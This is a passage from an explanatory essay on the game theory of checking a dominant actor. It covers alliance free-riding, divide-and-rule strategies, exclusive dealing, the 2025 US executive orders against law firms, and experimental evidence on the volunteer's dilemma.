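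Adding a fourth checker can break such a coalition. Suppose A, B and C need the help of E, with a strength of 6, to remove D, whose strength is 16. The four checkers have 18 of the 34 units of strength, and they can remove D only if all four take part. But once D was gone, A, B and C would have 12 of the remaining 18 units and could safely remove E. E therefore refuses to join, and D survives. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when all actors are of nearly equal strength and a majority decides, only coalitions of certain sizes can last: 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A group of four fails because three of its members can drop the fourth.

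These results depend heavily on the lack of binding promises. If B could credibly promise to leave A alone, the two could remove C. The model also assumes that any group that is strong enough can remove an actor without losses, so free-riding cannot arise. When challengers do suffer losses, distrust gives checkers a second reason to stay out. If the fight would weaken B, A has less to fear from B, but B has more reason to let A do the fighting.

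### Allies that must divide the gains

Rivals that combine may each leave the effort to the others and then fight over what they win. Economists study both problems using contests in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. Suppose three identical actors compete for a prize worth 1, with effort measured in the same units as the prize. If they act separately, each puts in 2/9, wins a third of the time and gets 1/9 on average after subtracting its effort.

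Suppose two of them form an alliance, pool their efforts and split the prize equally if they win. Each ally gains only half the prize from winning but still bears the full burden of its own effort. As Boudreau and Sanders explain, the allies' combined effort falls from 4/9 to 1/9, while the outsider still spends 2/9. The outsider's chance of winning doubles to two thirds and its payoff quadruples. The allies are no better off on average, because their savings in effort only offset their lower chance of winning. Economists call this the alliance formation puzzle, because it is unclear why anyone would join such an alliance.

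The allies do much worse if they expect to fight each other for the prize afterwards in a contest of the same kind. Each would spend a quarter of the prize's value on that second contest and be left with a quarter on average, so they have even less reason to put effort into beating the outsider. The table compares these cases with several proposed remedies.

| Arrangement | The two partners' combined chance of winning | Outsider's payoff | Each partner's payoff |
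|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Alliance with an equal split | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Alliance whose members then fight over the prize | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Equal split, effort costs allies 29 per cent less | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Split by contribution, effort costs allies 29 per cent less | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Equal split, allies choose their effort jointly | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

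The puzzle is strongest when the allies must divide what they win, such as territory or a market. If they want only to be safe from the outsider, and victory makes both fully safe, each values winning at 1 instead of one half. They still free-ride, but they win half the time, as a single opponent would, and have no prize to fight over.

One reply is that allies may have little room to free-ride. Boudreau and Sanders cite 2009 work by Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock, who argue that limits on what each actor can spend may solve the puzzle. If two weak actors can each spend at most 0.05, both spend the full amount whether or not they ally, because even half the prize justifies the last unit of effort. Their combined chance of winning is about 0.32 either way. An alliance of weak checkers against a much stronger actor may therefore lose nothing to free-riding, though in this example the allies also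 gain nothing by combining.

Alliances can also make effort less burdensome or more effective. For instance, air support can reduce ground troops' losses, and the troops can find targets for the aircraft. Boudreau and Sanders model this as a lower cost of effort for allies. In the table, a 29 per cent reduction in this cost raises each ally's payoff from 0.11 to 0.15. The allies still free-ride, and in this model an equal split never gives them more than an even chance of winning, however large the reduction. Other researchers instead model one ally's effort as more effective when the other also contributes, which gives each a direct reason to contribute.

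Boudreau and Sanders propose dividing the prize in proportion to each ally's contribution. An ally that supplies a third of the effort receives a third of the prize, so it loses part of its share if it holds back. This removes free-riding within the alliance. With the same saving in costs, the allies win 83 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent.

Most of the improvement in the allies' payoffs comes from the lower costs. Without them, proportional sharing gives the same outcome as having no alliance, because each ally has the same incentives as an independent actor. Proportional sharing also makes the allies compete for shares, so their payoffs rise much less than their chance of winning. The rule requires a divisible prize, contributions that the allies can measure, and a way to enforce the agreement on the winners. An actor that fears its partner's strength after victory may doubt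 that the partner will honour any sharing rule.

Allies might instead agree on how much each will spend. In *Alliances and strategic advantage in sequential-move contests*, Chang and Sellak study allies that choose their efforts together to maximise their combined payoff. These allies have an even chance of winning, compared with one third when each sets its own contribution. Their chance would be higher still, at two thirds, if they were independent rivals, because they would also spend effort on beating each other.

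Chang and Sellak also model a lone attacker that commits its effort before two defenders respond. If the defenders act independently, the attacker's effort equals 3/8 of the prize's value and each defender's equals 3/16. If they decide jointly, the attacker's effort falls to 1/4 and each defender's to 1/8. They conclude that joint decisions remove the attacker's first-mover advantage. However, the attacker matches the defenders' combined effort in both cases, so it still wins half the time.

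The alliance reduces total spending on the conflict from 3/4 to 1/2 of the prize's value. If the defenders split the prize equally, each one's payoff doubles from 1/16 to 1/8. Both gain from the alliance only if each receives between 3/8 and 5/8 of the prize, so a defender that insists on much more than half gives its partner a reason to leave. The attacker's payoff also doubles, from 1/8 to 1/4, so the alliance makes attacking more profitable too.

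## How does the strongest actor divide its rivals?

The dominant actor can set its rivals against one another by treating them differently or dealing with them separately, a strategy known as divide and rule. Sometimes it gives one rival what it takes from another, and sometimes the prospect of such a transfer is enough to divide them. Allies can also fall out on their own over the gains from victory.

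### Exploiting one group and sharing with the other

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can take wealth from one of two groups or from both, and fails only if both groups resist. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) assign numerical payoffs to this game. The table lists the payoffs of the ruler, group A and group B, in that order.

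| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Exploit A, share with B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

Each victim of exploitation loses 6, but half of that is wasted, so the ruler gains only 3 per victim. If he exploits A alone, he passes 1 of the 3 to B. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds.

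A ruler who exploits both groups takes a considerable risk. Each group gets 7 if both resist, 2 if it submits, and 1 if it resists alone. A group can therefore expect to gain by resisting if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that the other will resist too. Both groups submitting is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one.

If the ruler exploits only A, the risk of joint resistance disappears. B gets 9 by staying out and 7 by helping to defeat him, so it stays out. A knows this and submits. The ruler gets 8, which is more than the 6 he would get by leaving both groups alone, so he never leaves them alone in equilibrium, even though doing so would give the three parties the highest combined payoff. There are three equilibria in which nobody randomises: the ruler exploits only A, only B, or both, and nobody resists. Exploiting only one group is better for him if he thinks exploiting both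 has more than a one-in-three chance of provoking joint resistance.

B would stay out even without the payment, at least if the players play the game only once. If the ruler kept the whole 3 for himself, B would still get 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting, because resisting lowers B's payoff by 1 and rescuing A brings B no benefit.

Weingast looked to repeated play for a solution. If the groups face the ruler every year, B may defend A now so that A will defend B later. Suppose that if B doesn't help, the groups never cooperate again, and each year the ruler exploits one of them at random and shares the gains with the other. B then averages 5.5 in later years, compared with 8 if it helps and the ruler gives up. Helping lowers B's payoff by 2 this year and raises it by 2.5 in each later year, so B helps if it values next year's payoff at least 44 per cent as much as this year's. But if B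 expects to remain the ruler's favourite, it has no material reason to help, however patient it is, because it gets 9 every year by staying out and never more than 8 by helping.

The ruler can also base his choices on what happened before. Cason and Mui consider a ruler who keeps exploiting A as long as B stays out, but turns on B as soon as B resists. B's payoff then falls from 9 to 2 a year unless A resists in turn, and B can't be sure that A will. Even a group that dislikes the ruler's behaviour enough to accept some loss to oppose it may not take that risk.

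Weingast applied his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had suppressed one political party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. His brother and successor, James II, attacked the Tories' privileges as well. In terms of the table, James moved from exploiting one group to exploiting both, and leaders of both parties then joined in replacing him.

### Punishing whoever starts a challenge

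In Weingast's game, at least one group usually benefits from the ruler. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), explain how a ruler can exploit everyone and still face no challenge. In their model, one group must call for the ruler's removal and a second must agree. Before the second group decides, the ruler can impose a punitive tax on the first group and offer the proceeds to the second.

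Suppose two groups, A and B, each earn 10 a year and the ruler takes 4 from each. If A calls for his removal and B agrees, both keep the full 10 from then on. The ruler responds by seizing all of A's income for the year and offering it to B, whose own tax he also waives. If B accepts, it has 20 this year instead of 10, but 6 instead of 10 in every later year. B accepts if it values all the later years together less than 2.5 times as much as this one.

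A never makes the call if it foresees that B would accept. The ruler then doesn't need to punish A or reward B, and both go on paying 4 a year. An observer would see neither bribes nor repression, and might conclude that the groups were content or passive.

Outside income makes the threat stronger. If foreign aid or a mine gives the ruler another 10 to offer, B accepts unless the later years together matter to it at least five times as much as the current one. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier therefore expect this kind of rule to be more common where aid and natural resources give rulers revenue, and where their opponents are short-sighted. Their examples include Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic.

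The threat works only if B believes the ruler will pay the reward. Once the danger has passed, he would rather keep the money, so he must either pay B before it decides or have a reputation for keeping such bargains.

### The price of separate deals

A dominant actor may also pay checkers in advance not to challenge it. Suppose three checkers each lose 10 if it prevails, and stopping it takes two of them, at a cost of 4 each. The dominant actor offers each checker a payment in return for a binding promise not to challenge. Any checker that refuses will join the challenge if enough others refuse too. Since any two can stop the dominant actor, it must get two of the three to accept.

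The payment A requires depends on what it expects B and C to do. If it expects both to accept, it will take whatever is offered, because it cannot succeed alone and will lose the 10 either way. If it expects both to refuse, it will again take almost any payment, because the challenge will succeed without it and it would prefer to free-ride anyway. A has bargaining power only if it expects exactly one of the others to refuse, since its own choice then decides whether the challenge succeeds. Refusing would bring it 10 at a cost of 4, so it demands 6. The total price of buying off two checkers therefore lies anywhere between almost 0 and 12.

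Checkers in a mixed equilibrium are especially easy to buy, because they are already indifferent and even a tiny payment would tip the balance.

But buying off too few rivals can backfire. If only C sells, A and B know that they are both needed, so neither can free-ride on the other. If they trust each other to act, their challenge is certain to succeed, compared with an 81 per cent chance in the mixed equilibrium with all three checkers.

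If it takes k of n checkers to restrain the dominant actor, that actor must detach n − k + 1 of them to stay unchecked. The next table gives the range of total prices when a pivotal checker demands 6.

| Checkers | Threshold | Number to detach | Lowest total price | Highest total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | almost 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | almost 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 60 |
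| 10 | 2 | 9 | almost 0 | 54 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | almost 0 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | almost 0 | 6 |

When one challenger is enough, a checker that expects all the others to sell could still stop the dominant actor alone. The dominant actor must therefore pay every checker 6, and each additional checker raises the total by 6. When two or more challengers are needed, a checker that expects all the others to sell can't stop the dominant actor, so the lowest total price is close to zero however many checkers there are. Adding checkers raises the price only if they expect their own decisions to determine whether the dominant actor is stopped.

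A group that needs all its members is safe from free-riding, but the dominant actor has to buy only one of them.

### Exclusive contracts

Economists worked out much of this logic while studying monopolists that pay customers not to buy from competitors. A new competitor often needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs, so customers can check the monopolist only if enough of them stay free to buy from the competitor. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a market with 100 customers in which a competitor needs 15. A monopolist that signs up 86 of them leaves only 14, which keeps the competitor out.

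Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that a monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the seller, so a seller that had to compensate its customers for giving up competition would lose money. In their reply, Rasmusen and colleagues agree that this holds when a single free customer is enough to attract a competitor (a threshold of one). But if a competitor needs several, a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, and may do so for almost no payment.

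Examples from court records include Alcoa, which had electricity companies promise not to supply rival aluminium makers, and the *Lorain Journal*, a newspaper that refused advertisements from businesses that dealt with its rival. The *Journal* penalised businesses instead of paying them, but the effect is similar. A business gains little by defying the newspaper if it expects too few others to do the same.

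Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000) corrected the analysis in a comment on the paper. The original model has the monopolist offer every customer the same payment, but one of the proofs assumes it pays only as many customers as it needs. Segal and Whinston treated these as separate cases. If every customer gets the same offer, the monopolist can exclude rivals cheaply only if customers fail to coordinate. If it can offer customers different payments, it may exclude rivals even when customers coordinate well, because it can fully compensate some and recover the money from the others.

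Suppose a monopoly costs each of 100 customers 14 and earns the seller 10 from each. If the seller needs 60 signatures to exclude rivals, it can pay 60 customers 14 each, for a total of 840, and still profit because it earns 1,000. The other 40 customers receive nothing and cannot prevent the exclusion. If the seller needs 90 signatures, full compensation costs 1,260, so exclusion is profitable only if some customers sign for less than they lose. Similarly, a dominant actor that takes 10 from each of three actors who could check it can afford to give two of them 6 each, if it keeps more than 12 of the 30.

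In their published response, *Naked Exclusion* (2000), Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley accepted the correction and restated their view that exclusion is normally unprofitable but can be profitable under limited conditions.

### Asking one at a time

The dominant actor may be able to pay even less if it approaches the checkers in turn. In the example with three checkers, suppose that prevailing is worth more than 12 to the dominant actor. It asks A first. If A refuses, B and C become pivotal, but the dominant actor can afford to pay them 6 each. A can't prevent the outcome by refusing, so it accepts almost nothing. The dominant actor then asks B, which also accepts almost nothing because the dominant actor will pay C 6 if B refuses. Both checkers settle for so little because everyone knows that the dominant actor could pay 12.

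If prevailing is worth between 6 and 12, the dominant actor cannot afford to buy both B and C at the full price. A is then pivotal and demands 6. Once A has sold, B is in no stronger a position than before, so the total price is 6.

Adding checkers can make this method cheaper. Suppose that prevailing is worth 32 to the dominant actor regardless of the group's size, and that a fifth of the checkers must challenge to stop it. The checkers answer publicly, one at a time, and cannot change their answers.

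| Checkers | Threshold | Number to detach | Price if every seller demands 6 | Price of offers made in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 54 | 24 |
| 20 | 4 | 17 | 102 | 12 |
| 30 | 6 | 25 | 150 | almost 0 |

The dominant actor needs nine of the ten checkers to sell. If the first checker refused, the dominant actor would need all nine others, and buying them would cost 54, more than the prize is worth. The first checker can therefore stop it by refusing, so it demands 6. The next three do the same. After those four have sold, the dominant actor needs five of the remaining six. If one of the six refused, the dominant actor would be willing to pay the other five a total of 30. None of the six can stop it by refusing alone, so they sell for almost nothing.

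With thirty checkers, the dominant actor can still succeed if five refuse. It could make up for losing any one checker for less than 32, so even the first one it approaches has no bargaining power. Several checkers might win if they refused together, but each must answer alone. Segal and Whinston found the same tendency in exclusive dealing, where a seller that approaches customers in turn can exclude a competitor at almost no cost if there are enough customers.

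Real people may not reason so far ahead, or may refuse an insultingly low offer out of spite. In *Naked exclusion in the lab*, a laboratory test of these models, sellers who approached buyers in turn kept competitors out more often than those who approached them all at once, but contrary to the theory, they had to pay substantial sums. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, found that letting buyers communicate made exclusion less likely if the seller had to offer them all the same terms. Among buyers who could communicate, exclusion was more likely when the seller could offer them different terms.

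### Destroying trust

A dominant actor can divide its checkers without paying any of them if it can make them doubt one another. *Divide and Conquer* (Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule, 2010) classifies ways of dividing a group by the game its members are playing. One such game is the stag hunt, in which the danger is that members fail to coordinate. Suppose a challenge succeeds only if all three checkers join, at the usual cost of 4 and benefit of 10. Each will join only if it is at least about 63 per cent confident in each of the others, assuming that the other two decide independently. The dominant actor can end the challenge by blocking communication or spreading rumours of a secret deal until confidence falls below that level.

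Posner, Spier and Vermeule also consider a prisoner's dilemma that the members play repeatedly with no fixed end. In the total-effort example of the first section, each of three checkers gets 5 if all challenge, while one that stays out gets 6. If a single defection ends their cooperation for good, each has a reason to keep contributing. The bribe needed to make one defect depends on how much it cares about the future. If next year matters half as much as this year, cooperation is worth 10 in total and defection 6, so a bribe of just over 4 is enough. If next year matters 90 per cent as much, cooperation is worth 50, and the bribe must exceed 44. The strongest actor must therefore pay much more to divide a long-standing alliance than to divide partners who expect to part soon.

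They apply their analysis to subjects ranging from labour law and bankruptcy to imperialism, and point out that dividing a group sometimes benefits society. Competition authorities, for instance, promise leniency to the first member of a price cartel that confesses, which gives every member a reason to distrust the rest.

### Attacking one checker at a time

The dominant actor can attack its rivals one at a time instead of making separate deals with them. Suppose it has a strength of 5 and three checkers, A, B and C, have 2 each. All three together are stronger than it (6 to 5), but any two are weaker (4 to 5). If it attacks C, A and B can save C only if both help. If they do nothing and C falls, they will be too weak to save themselves later.

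If A helps C, it loses 4 now but avoids a possible loss of 10 later. Ignoring the delay, and assuming that B will help, A should join if it thinks the dominant actor is more than 40 per cent likely to attack it after defeating C. If A and B are certain that the dominant actor will attack them both, each has a strong reason to fight for C. Attacking one rival at a time therefore works best when the others can hope that the attacks will stop.

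The dominant actor can encourage each rival to hope it will be spared by reassuring them separately. Suppose everyone knows that it will attack only one more checker after C. If A and B each put their own risk at 50 per cent, both help C. A promise that lowers A's estimate to 30 per cent keeps A out, and C then falls even if B raises its own estimate to 70 per cent. The state of Qin in ancient China also dealt with its neighbours separately while conquering them. Such promises stop working once the dominant actor publicly breaks one, unless the remaining checkers are by then too weak for the breach to matter.

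### Giving up resources to break a coalition

A coalition may also threaten the dominant actor's survival. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), R. Harrison Wagner showed how a threatened state can save itself by ceding resources to one of its attackers. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed a similar theory around the same time. In a simple version, any state or coalition with more than half of all resources can defeat the others without losses, and captured resources are as useful to the winner as they were to the loser.

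Suppose the dominant actor, D, has 45 units of territory, A has 30 and B has 25. A and B together have 55 and plan to divide D's territory between them. Neither can let the other end up with more than 50, since it would then be at the other's mercy. The only safe division therefore gives 20 units to A and 25 to B, leaving each with half.

D can offer A those 20 units before the war starts. A would then have 50, the most it could have hoped to hold after the war, while B and D would have 25 each. The coalition would collapse, because A would have nothing more to gain by helping B. B would also have to protect D, the state it was about to attack, because if A took even one unit from D, A would have more than half and could conquer B as well.

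A smaller gift would not protect D, because A could still gain by fighting alongside B. D survives but loses its dominance, since A now has twice as much as either of the others. This tactic is better suited to an actor that fears for its existence than to one that wants to stay dominant.

Not every state can protect itself in this way. Niou and Ordeshook call a state essential if it could turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining. With resources of 30, 30, 30 and 10, the smallest state is inessential, because any two of the larger states already have more than half the total, while one larger state and the smallest together have only 40. None of the others therefore needs to preserve it.

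The model also assumes that strength is easy to transfer and that the larger side always wins. D's offer might fail if A doubted it could hold its new territory, or if B could strike before the transfer was complete. The dominant actor in the earlier examples could use money, which is easier to hand over than land.

### The US law firms that received executive orders

In March and April 2025, President Donald Trump signed a series of executive orders against individual US law firms. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, ended federal contracts and barred the firms' employees from federal buildings, according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump's sanctions against them* (2026). WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders that sought to punish 4 elite law firms* reports that several firms told the courts the orders would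 effectively bankrupt them.

Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over the executive orders targeting them. Four different district judges found the orders unconstitutional and permanently blocked them. At least nine other firms settled, promising free legal work for causes the administration supports, worth nearly $1 billion in total by the White House's count. Most of these firms were trying to avoid an order, but Paul Weiss had already received one. The president withdrew it after the firm pledged tens of millions of dollars' worth of work, according to CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*.

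The government says the orders address racial discrimination, national security risks and other problems at certain firms, and that the president has the authority to decide matters such as who holds a security clearance. Paul Clement, the lawyer for the four firms, argues that Trump was punishing them for their clients and for lawyers who had angered him. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and Susman Godfrey had represented Dominion Voting Systems against Fox News. WilmerHale and Jenner & Block had employed lawyers who worked on the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election.

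The case has some features of the separate-deals model. Each firm faced pressure individually and could make its own terms. The firms also compete, so one under sanctions had reason to fear losing clients to a rival. A court precedent against such orders would protect even firms that never sued, so those that settled could benefit from a victory while leaving the cost and risk of litigation to others.

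The threshold was different here, however, because a firm could sue without others joining it, and each of the four that sued won protection from the order against it. By the reasoning above, a firm sure of winning quickly would not have settled cheaply just because others did. Settling may have made sense for firms that doubted they would win or feared losing clients before a court could act.

The public record does not show which firms, if any, were free-riding, because a firm that expected others to sue could have signed the same settlement as one that expected every lawsuit to fail. The record also does not establish that the government set out to divide the firms, or that the firms would have done better by refusing together. The government did not choose its targets at random, so the ratio of nine settlements to four lawsuits is a poor guide to how firms in general would respond. Settling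 also had a downside for several firms. WHIO reports that many prominent lawyers left them, saying that their employers had given in to unlawful intimidation.

The profession has also acted collectively through the American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, which is challenging the orders in a separate lawsuit with Susman Godfrey as its counsel. According to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*, the Justice Department has again asked the judge to disqualify the firm because Susman Godfrey's lawyers might have to testify.

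The four firms' cases remain unresolved. In March 2026, the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals, then reversed itself in less than a day. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments in May, and Clement was still awaiting its ruling on 19 November 2026. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that he said the case could go to the Supreme Court, especially if the panel is divided. If the government wins, the four firms could face the sanctions that the other firms paid to avoid.

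## What do experiments and field studies show?

The law firms' settlements show how hard it is to identify free-riding from the public record, because outsiders can see that a firm settled but not what it expected the other firms to do. In an experiment, researchers set the benefit, the cost and the number of players, so they can compare people's behavior with a model's predictions. But the players are usually students with a few euros at stake, which matters more for some results than for others.

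### Does a larger group fail more often?

In the mixed equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma, each player acts less often as the group grows, and the chance that nobody acts rises. Weesie and Franzen tested this by mailing a questionnaire to students at the University of Berne. Of those students, 465 returned it with every control question answered correctly. Each student belonged to a group of two, four or eight. Everyone in the group would get 100 points, worth 10 Swiss francs, if at least one member volunteered. In one version each volunteer paid 40 points, which gave the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the three-checker game.

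| Group size | Predicted rate of volunteering | Observed rate | Predicted chance that nobody volunteers | Chance implied by the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

At these rates, pairs and groups of four would fail at least as often as the theory predicts. Groups of eight would fail much less often than predicted, because their members volunteered at twice the predicted rate. Each row is based on only about 40 students, so none of these gaps is conclusive by itself.

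A larger experiment found a similar pattern. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, for a benefit of €10 each. Volunteering cost either €5 or €8, and every participant knew the group's size.

| Group size | Predicted rate, cost €5 | Observed rate, cost €5 | Predicted rate, cost €8 | Observed rate, cost €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
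| 15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 39 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| About 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | less than 0.01 | 0.18 |

Of the groups of three, 67 per cent had a volunteer when the cost was €5 and 41 per cent when it was €8. The equilibrium predictions were 65 and 28 per cent. Every larger group had at least one volunteer, although the predicted chance was only about 50 per cent at the lower cost and 20 per cent at the higher. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but if a fifth of people volunteer, a group that size will almost always have at least one volunteer.

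These people played once and had no chance to learn. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 over 20 rounds, according to Kopányi-Peuker. In larger groups, individuals volunteered less often, as the theory predicts, but rounds without any volunteer were also rarer, which contradicts it. Inexperience alone therefore does not seem to explain the success of larger groups.

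The results for small groups bear most directly on states, since usually only a few governments are in a position to stop a rising power. Free-riding left a third of the groups of three without a volunteer when the cost of volunteering was lower, and well over half when it was higher, even though each member could have profited by acting alone.

Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which any of three players could invest within two minutes, and the round ended as soon as one did. About 84 per cent of the groups succeeded, more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, but in roughly two thirds of those cases the investment came at the last moment. The delay did no harm because the cost and the benefit stayed the same until time ran out. If a dominant actor were growing while the others waited, the same delay would make the eventual challenge harder.

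### Why do people volunteer more than predicted?

Goeree and colleagues explain the success of larger groups by adding error to the model. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose the better option more often than the worse one and allow for each other's mistakes. Errors matter more in large groups because one mistaken volunteer is enough for success.

An example with the usual benefit of 10 and cost of 4 shows the size of the effect. Suppose a checker is equally likely to challenge or stay out when both are worth the same, and each 2-unit increase in the relative value of challenging multiplies its odds of challenging by about 2.7. A checker that is certain somebody else will act still challenges about 12 per cent of the time, although challenging is then worth 4 less than staying out. The table gives the chance that nobody challenges. The last column multiplies both the benefit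 and the cost by ten and leaves the tendency to err unchanged.

| Checkers | No errors | With errors | With errors, stakes ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.40 | almost 0 | 0.31 |

If the model allows for mistakes, failure becomes less likely as the group grows, which matches the laboratory results. With higher stakes, mistakes do more harm and become rarer, and the original prediction that larger groups fail more often largely holds again. So if mistakes explain the laboratory results, those results are weak evidence about large groups facing high-stakes challenges. But governments do make serious mistakes, and these may not become rarer in proportion to the stakes.

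Some participants may have volunteered to be safe. In Kopányi-Peuker's questionnaire, volunteers agreed more strongly that they wanted to be sure of earning something than that they wanted to make everyone better off. In the group of 103, about a fifth volunteered, so each volunteer paid €5 to insure against a chance far below one in a billion that nobody else would volunteer. Perhaps they underestimated how many others would. Women volunteered more often than men, and economics students less often than other students. Training in strategic reasoning may bring people closer to the equilibrium, but people inclined to free-ride may also be more likely to choose economics.

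A field experiment found no effect of team size on people's willingness to volunteer. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people through a German online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. After each worker had rated 30 comments for €0.90, the researchers asked for one volunteer from the worker's team to rate another 30. If anyone on the team agreed, every member would get a further €0.90. In teams of 3, 30 and 300, between 51 and 55 per cent of workers volunteered, and a repeat with 2,733 participants gave almost the same rates.

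The workers appear to have understood the offer, since 93 per cent of those asked afterwards remembered their team's size correctly. With no bonus, 27 per cent agreed to do the extra work, and 68 per cent agreed when only those who did it received the bonus. Fewer volunteered when a teammate could earn the bonus for them, so free-riding made some difference.

The 27 per cent who worked for nothing fit a model in which the burden of helping varies from person to person and some people would rather do the job than leave it undone. In a team of 300, about 80 such people would make everyone else's help unnecessary. But about half the team volunteered, so it seems that many people did work they didn't want to do and that nobody needed.

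Mistaken beliefs account for some of this. On average, workers in teams of 300 put the chance that at least one teammate would volunteer at 71 per cent, when it was practically 100. But workers who were more confident that a teammate would volunteer were also more likely to volunteer themselves, by about half a percentage point for each extra point of confidence, whereas free-riding would predict the opposite. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people did not want to look selfish, to themselves or to the employer, when they thought others were helping. Causation may also run the other way, since people who volunteer may assume that others are like them.

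The researchers also suspected that workers ignored team size because their ratings would help research on hate speech. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some participants that nobody would use the extra ratings. In that group, volunteering fell from 72 per cent in teams of three to 55 per cent in teams of 30. Among participants whose ratings did serve a purpose, it fell from 73 to 64 per cent, which was not statistically significant. But each of the four conditions had only about 85 people, so the difference between a 17-point fall and a 9-point fall could easily be due to chance. This is therefore weak evidence that purpose matters.

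Allied governments may also dislike being seen to shirk, and officials may value a cause for its own sake. But the burden in this experiment was typically about 15 minutes of work. A sense of duty strong enough to overcome that may not be strong enough to make a country risk a war or give up a large export market.

### Unequal costs, shared costs and thresholds

The mixed equilibrium implausibly predicts that the checker who would lose least by acting will act least often. But Kopányi-Peuker reports that in an experiment with groups of two and six, people with higher costs volunteered less often, as they had in Diekmann's earlier test on students. This result probably applies to states too, because it requires only that the checkers notice which of them is best placed to act, and governments usually know a good deal about one another's armies and locations.

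Raising everyone's cost of volunteering had a less consistent effect. In Kopányi-Peuker's experiment, it significantly reduced volunteering in groups of three but not in any larger group. People who volunteer partly by mistake or out of duty may not care much about the exact cost. Participants in groups of three behaved more as if they were weighing the cost against the chance that they were needed.

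Weesie and Franzen also tested whether people volunteer more when volunteers split the cost equally. Splitting it roughly doubled the odds that a student volunteered, other things being equal.

| Group size | Cost 40, paid in full | Cost 40, shared | Cost 80, paid in full | Cost 80, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

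The largest gain was in pairs with a cost of 80, where the theory predicted that each member's chance of volunteering would rise from 0.20 to only 0.33. At the observed rates, the chance that such a pair has at least one volunteer rises from 38 to 78 per cent. Two allies considering an expensive challenge might therefore benefit greatly from agreeing to share the cost. But the students could be sure that a second volunteer would bear half, whereas an ally that goes to war first has to trust its partner to pay its share later.

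In all these experiments, one volunteer is enough, but a challenge to a dominant actor may need several. Kopányi-Peuker notes that evidence on group size in threshold games is scarce. Murnighan and colleagues (1993) gave students hypothetical scenarios. More students offered to volunteer when the group needed more volunteers, while the effect of group size was irregular. The students had no money at stake, so their answers are weak evidence of whether a coalition that needs four members would find them.

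### Resisting a leader who favours one group

In Weingast's game, a ruler can exploit one group and share some of the proceeds with the other, and fails only if both resist. Cason and Mui tested it on 522 students in the United States and Australia. Students played in threes, with one as the leader and two who could resist. Each played at least 48 rounds and usually earned the equivalent of US$20 to US$45. The instructions used neutral wording and labelled the choices with letters rather than as exploitation or resistance.

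Some participants met new partners every round. Others kept the same partners for 50 rounds, for 8 rounds, or for a random number of rounds, with a one-in-eight chance of ending after each. In half of the versions, the two potential resisters could first send each other a message saying which option they intended to choose. The messages were not binding, and the leader never saw them. The table gives average results after the first 20 rounds, in per cent.

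| Partners | Leader exploits someone, no messages | Leader exploits someone, messages | Joint resistance when one is exploited, no messages | Joint resistance when one is exploited, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 92.5 | 75.3 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4 | 44.3 | 14.0 | 22.4 |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8 | 60.1 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
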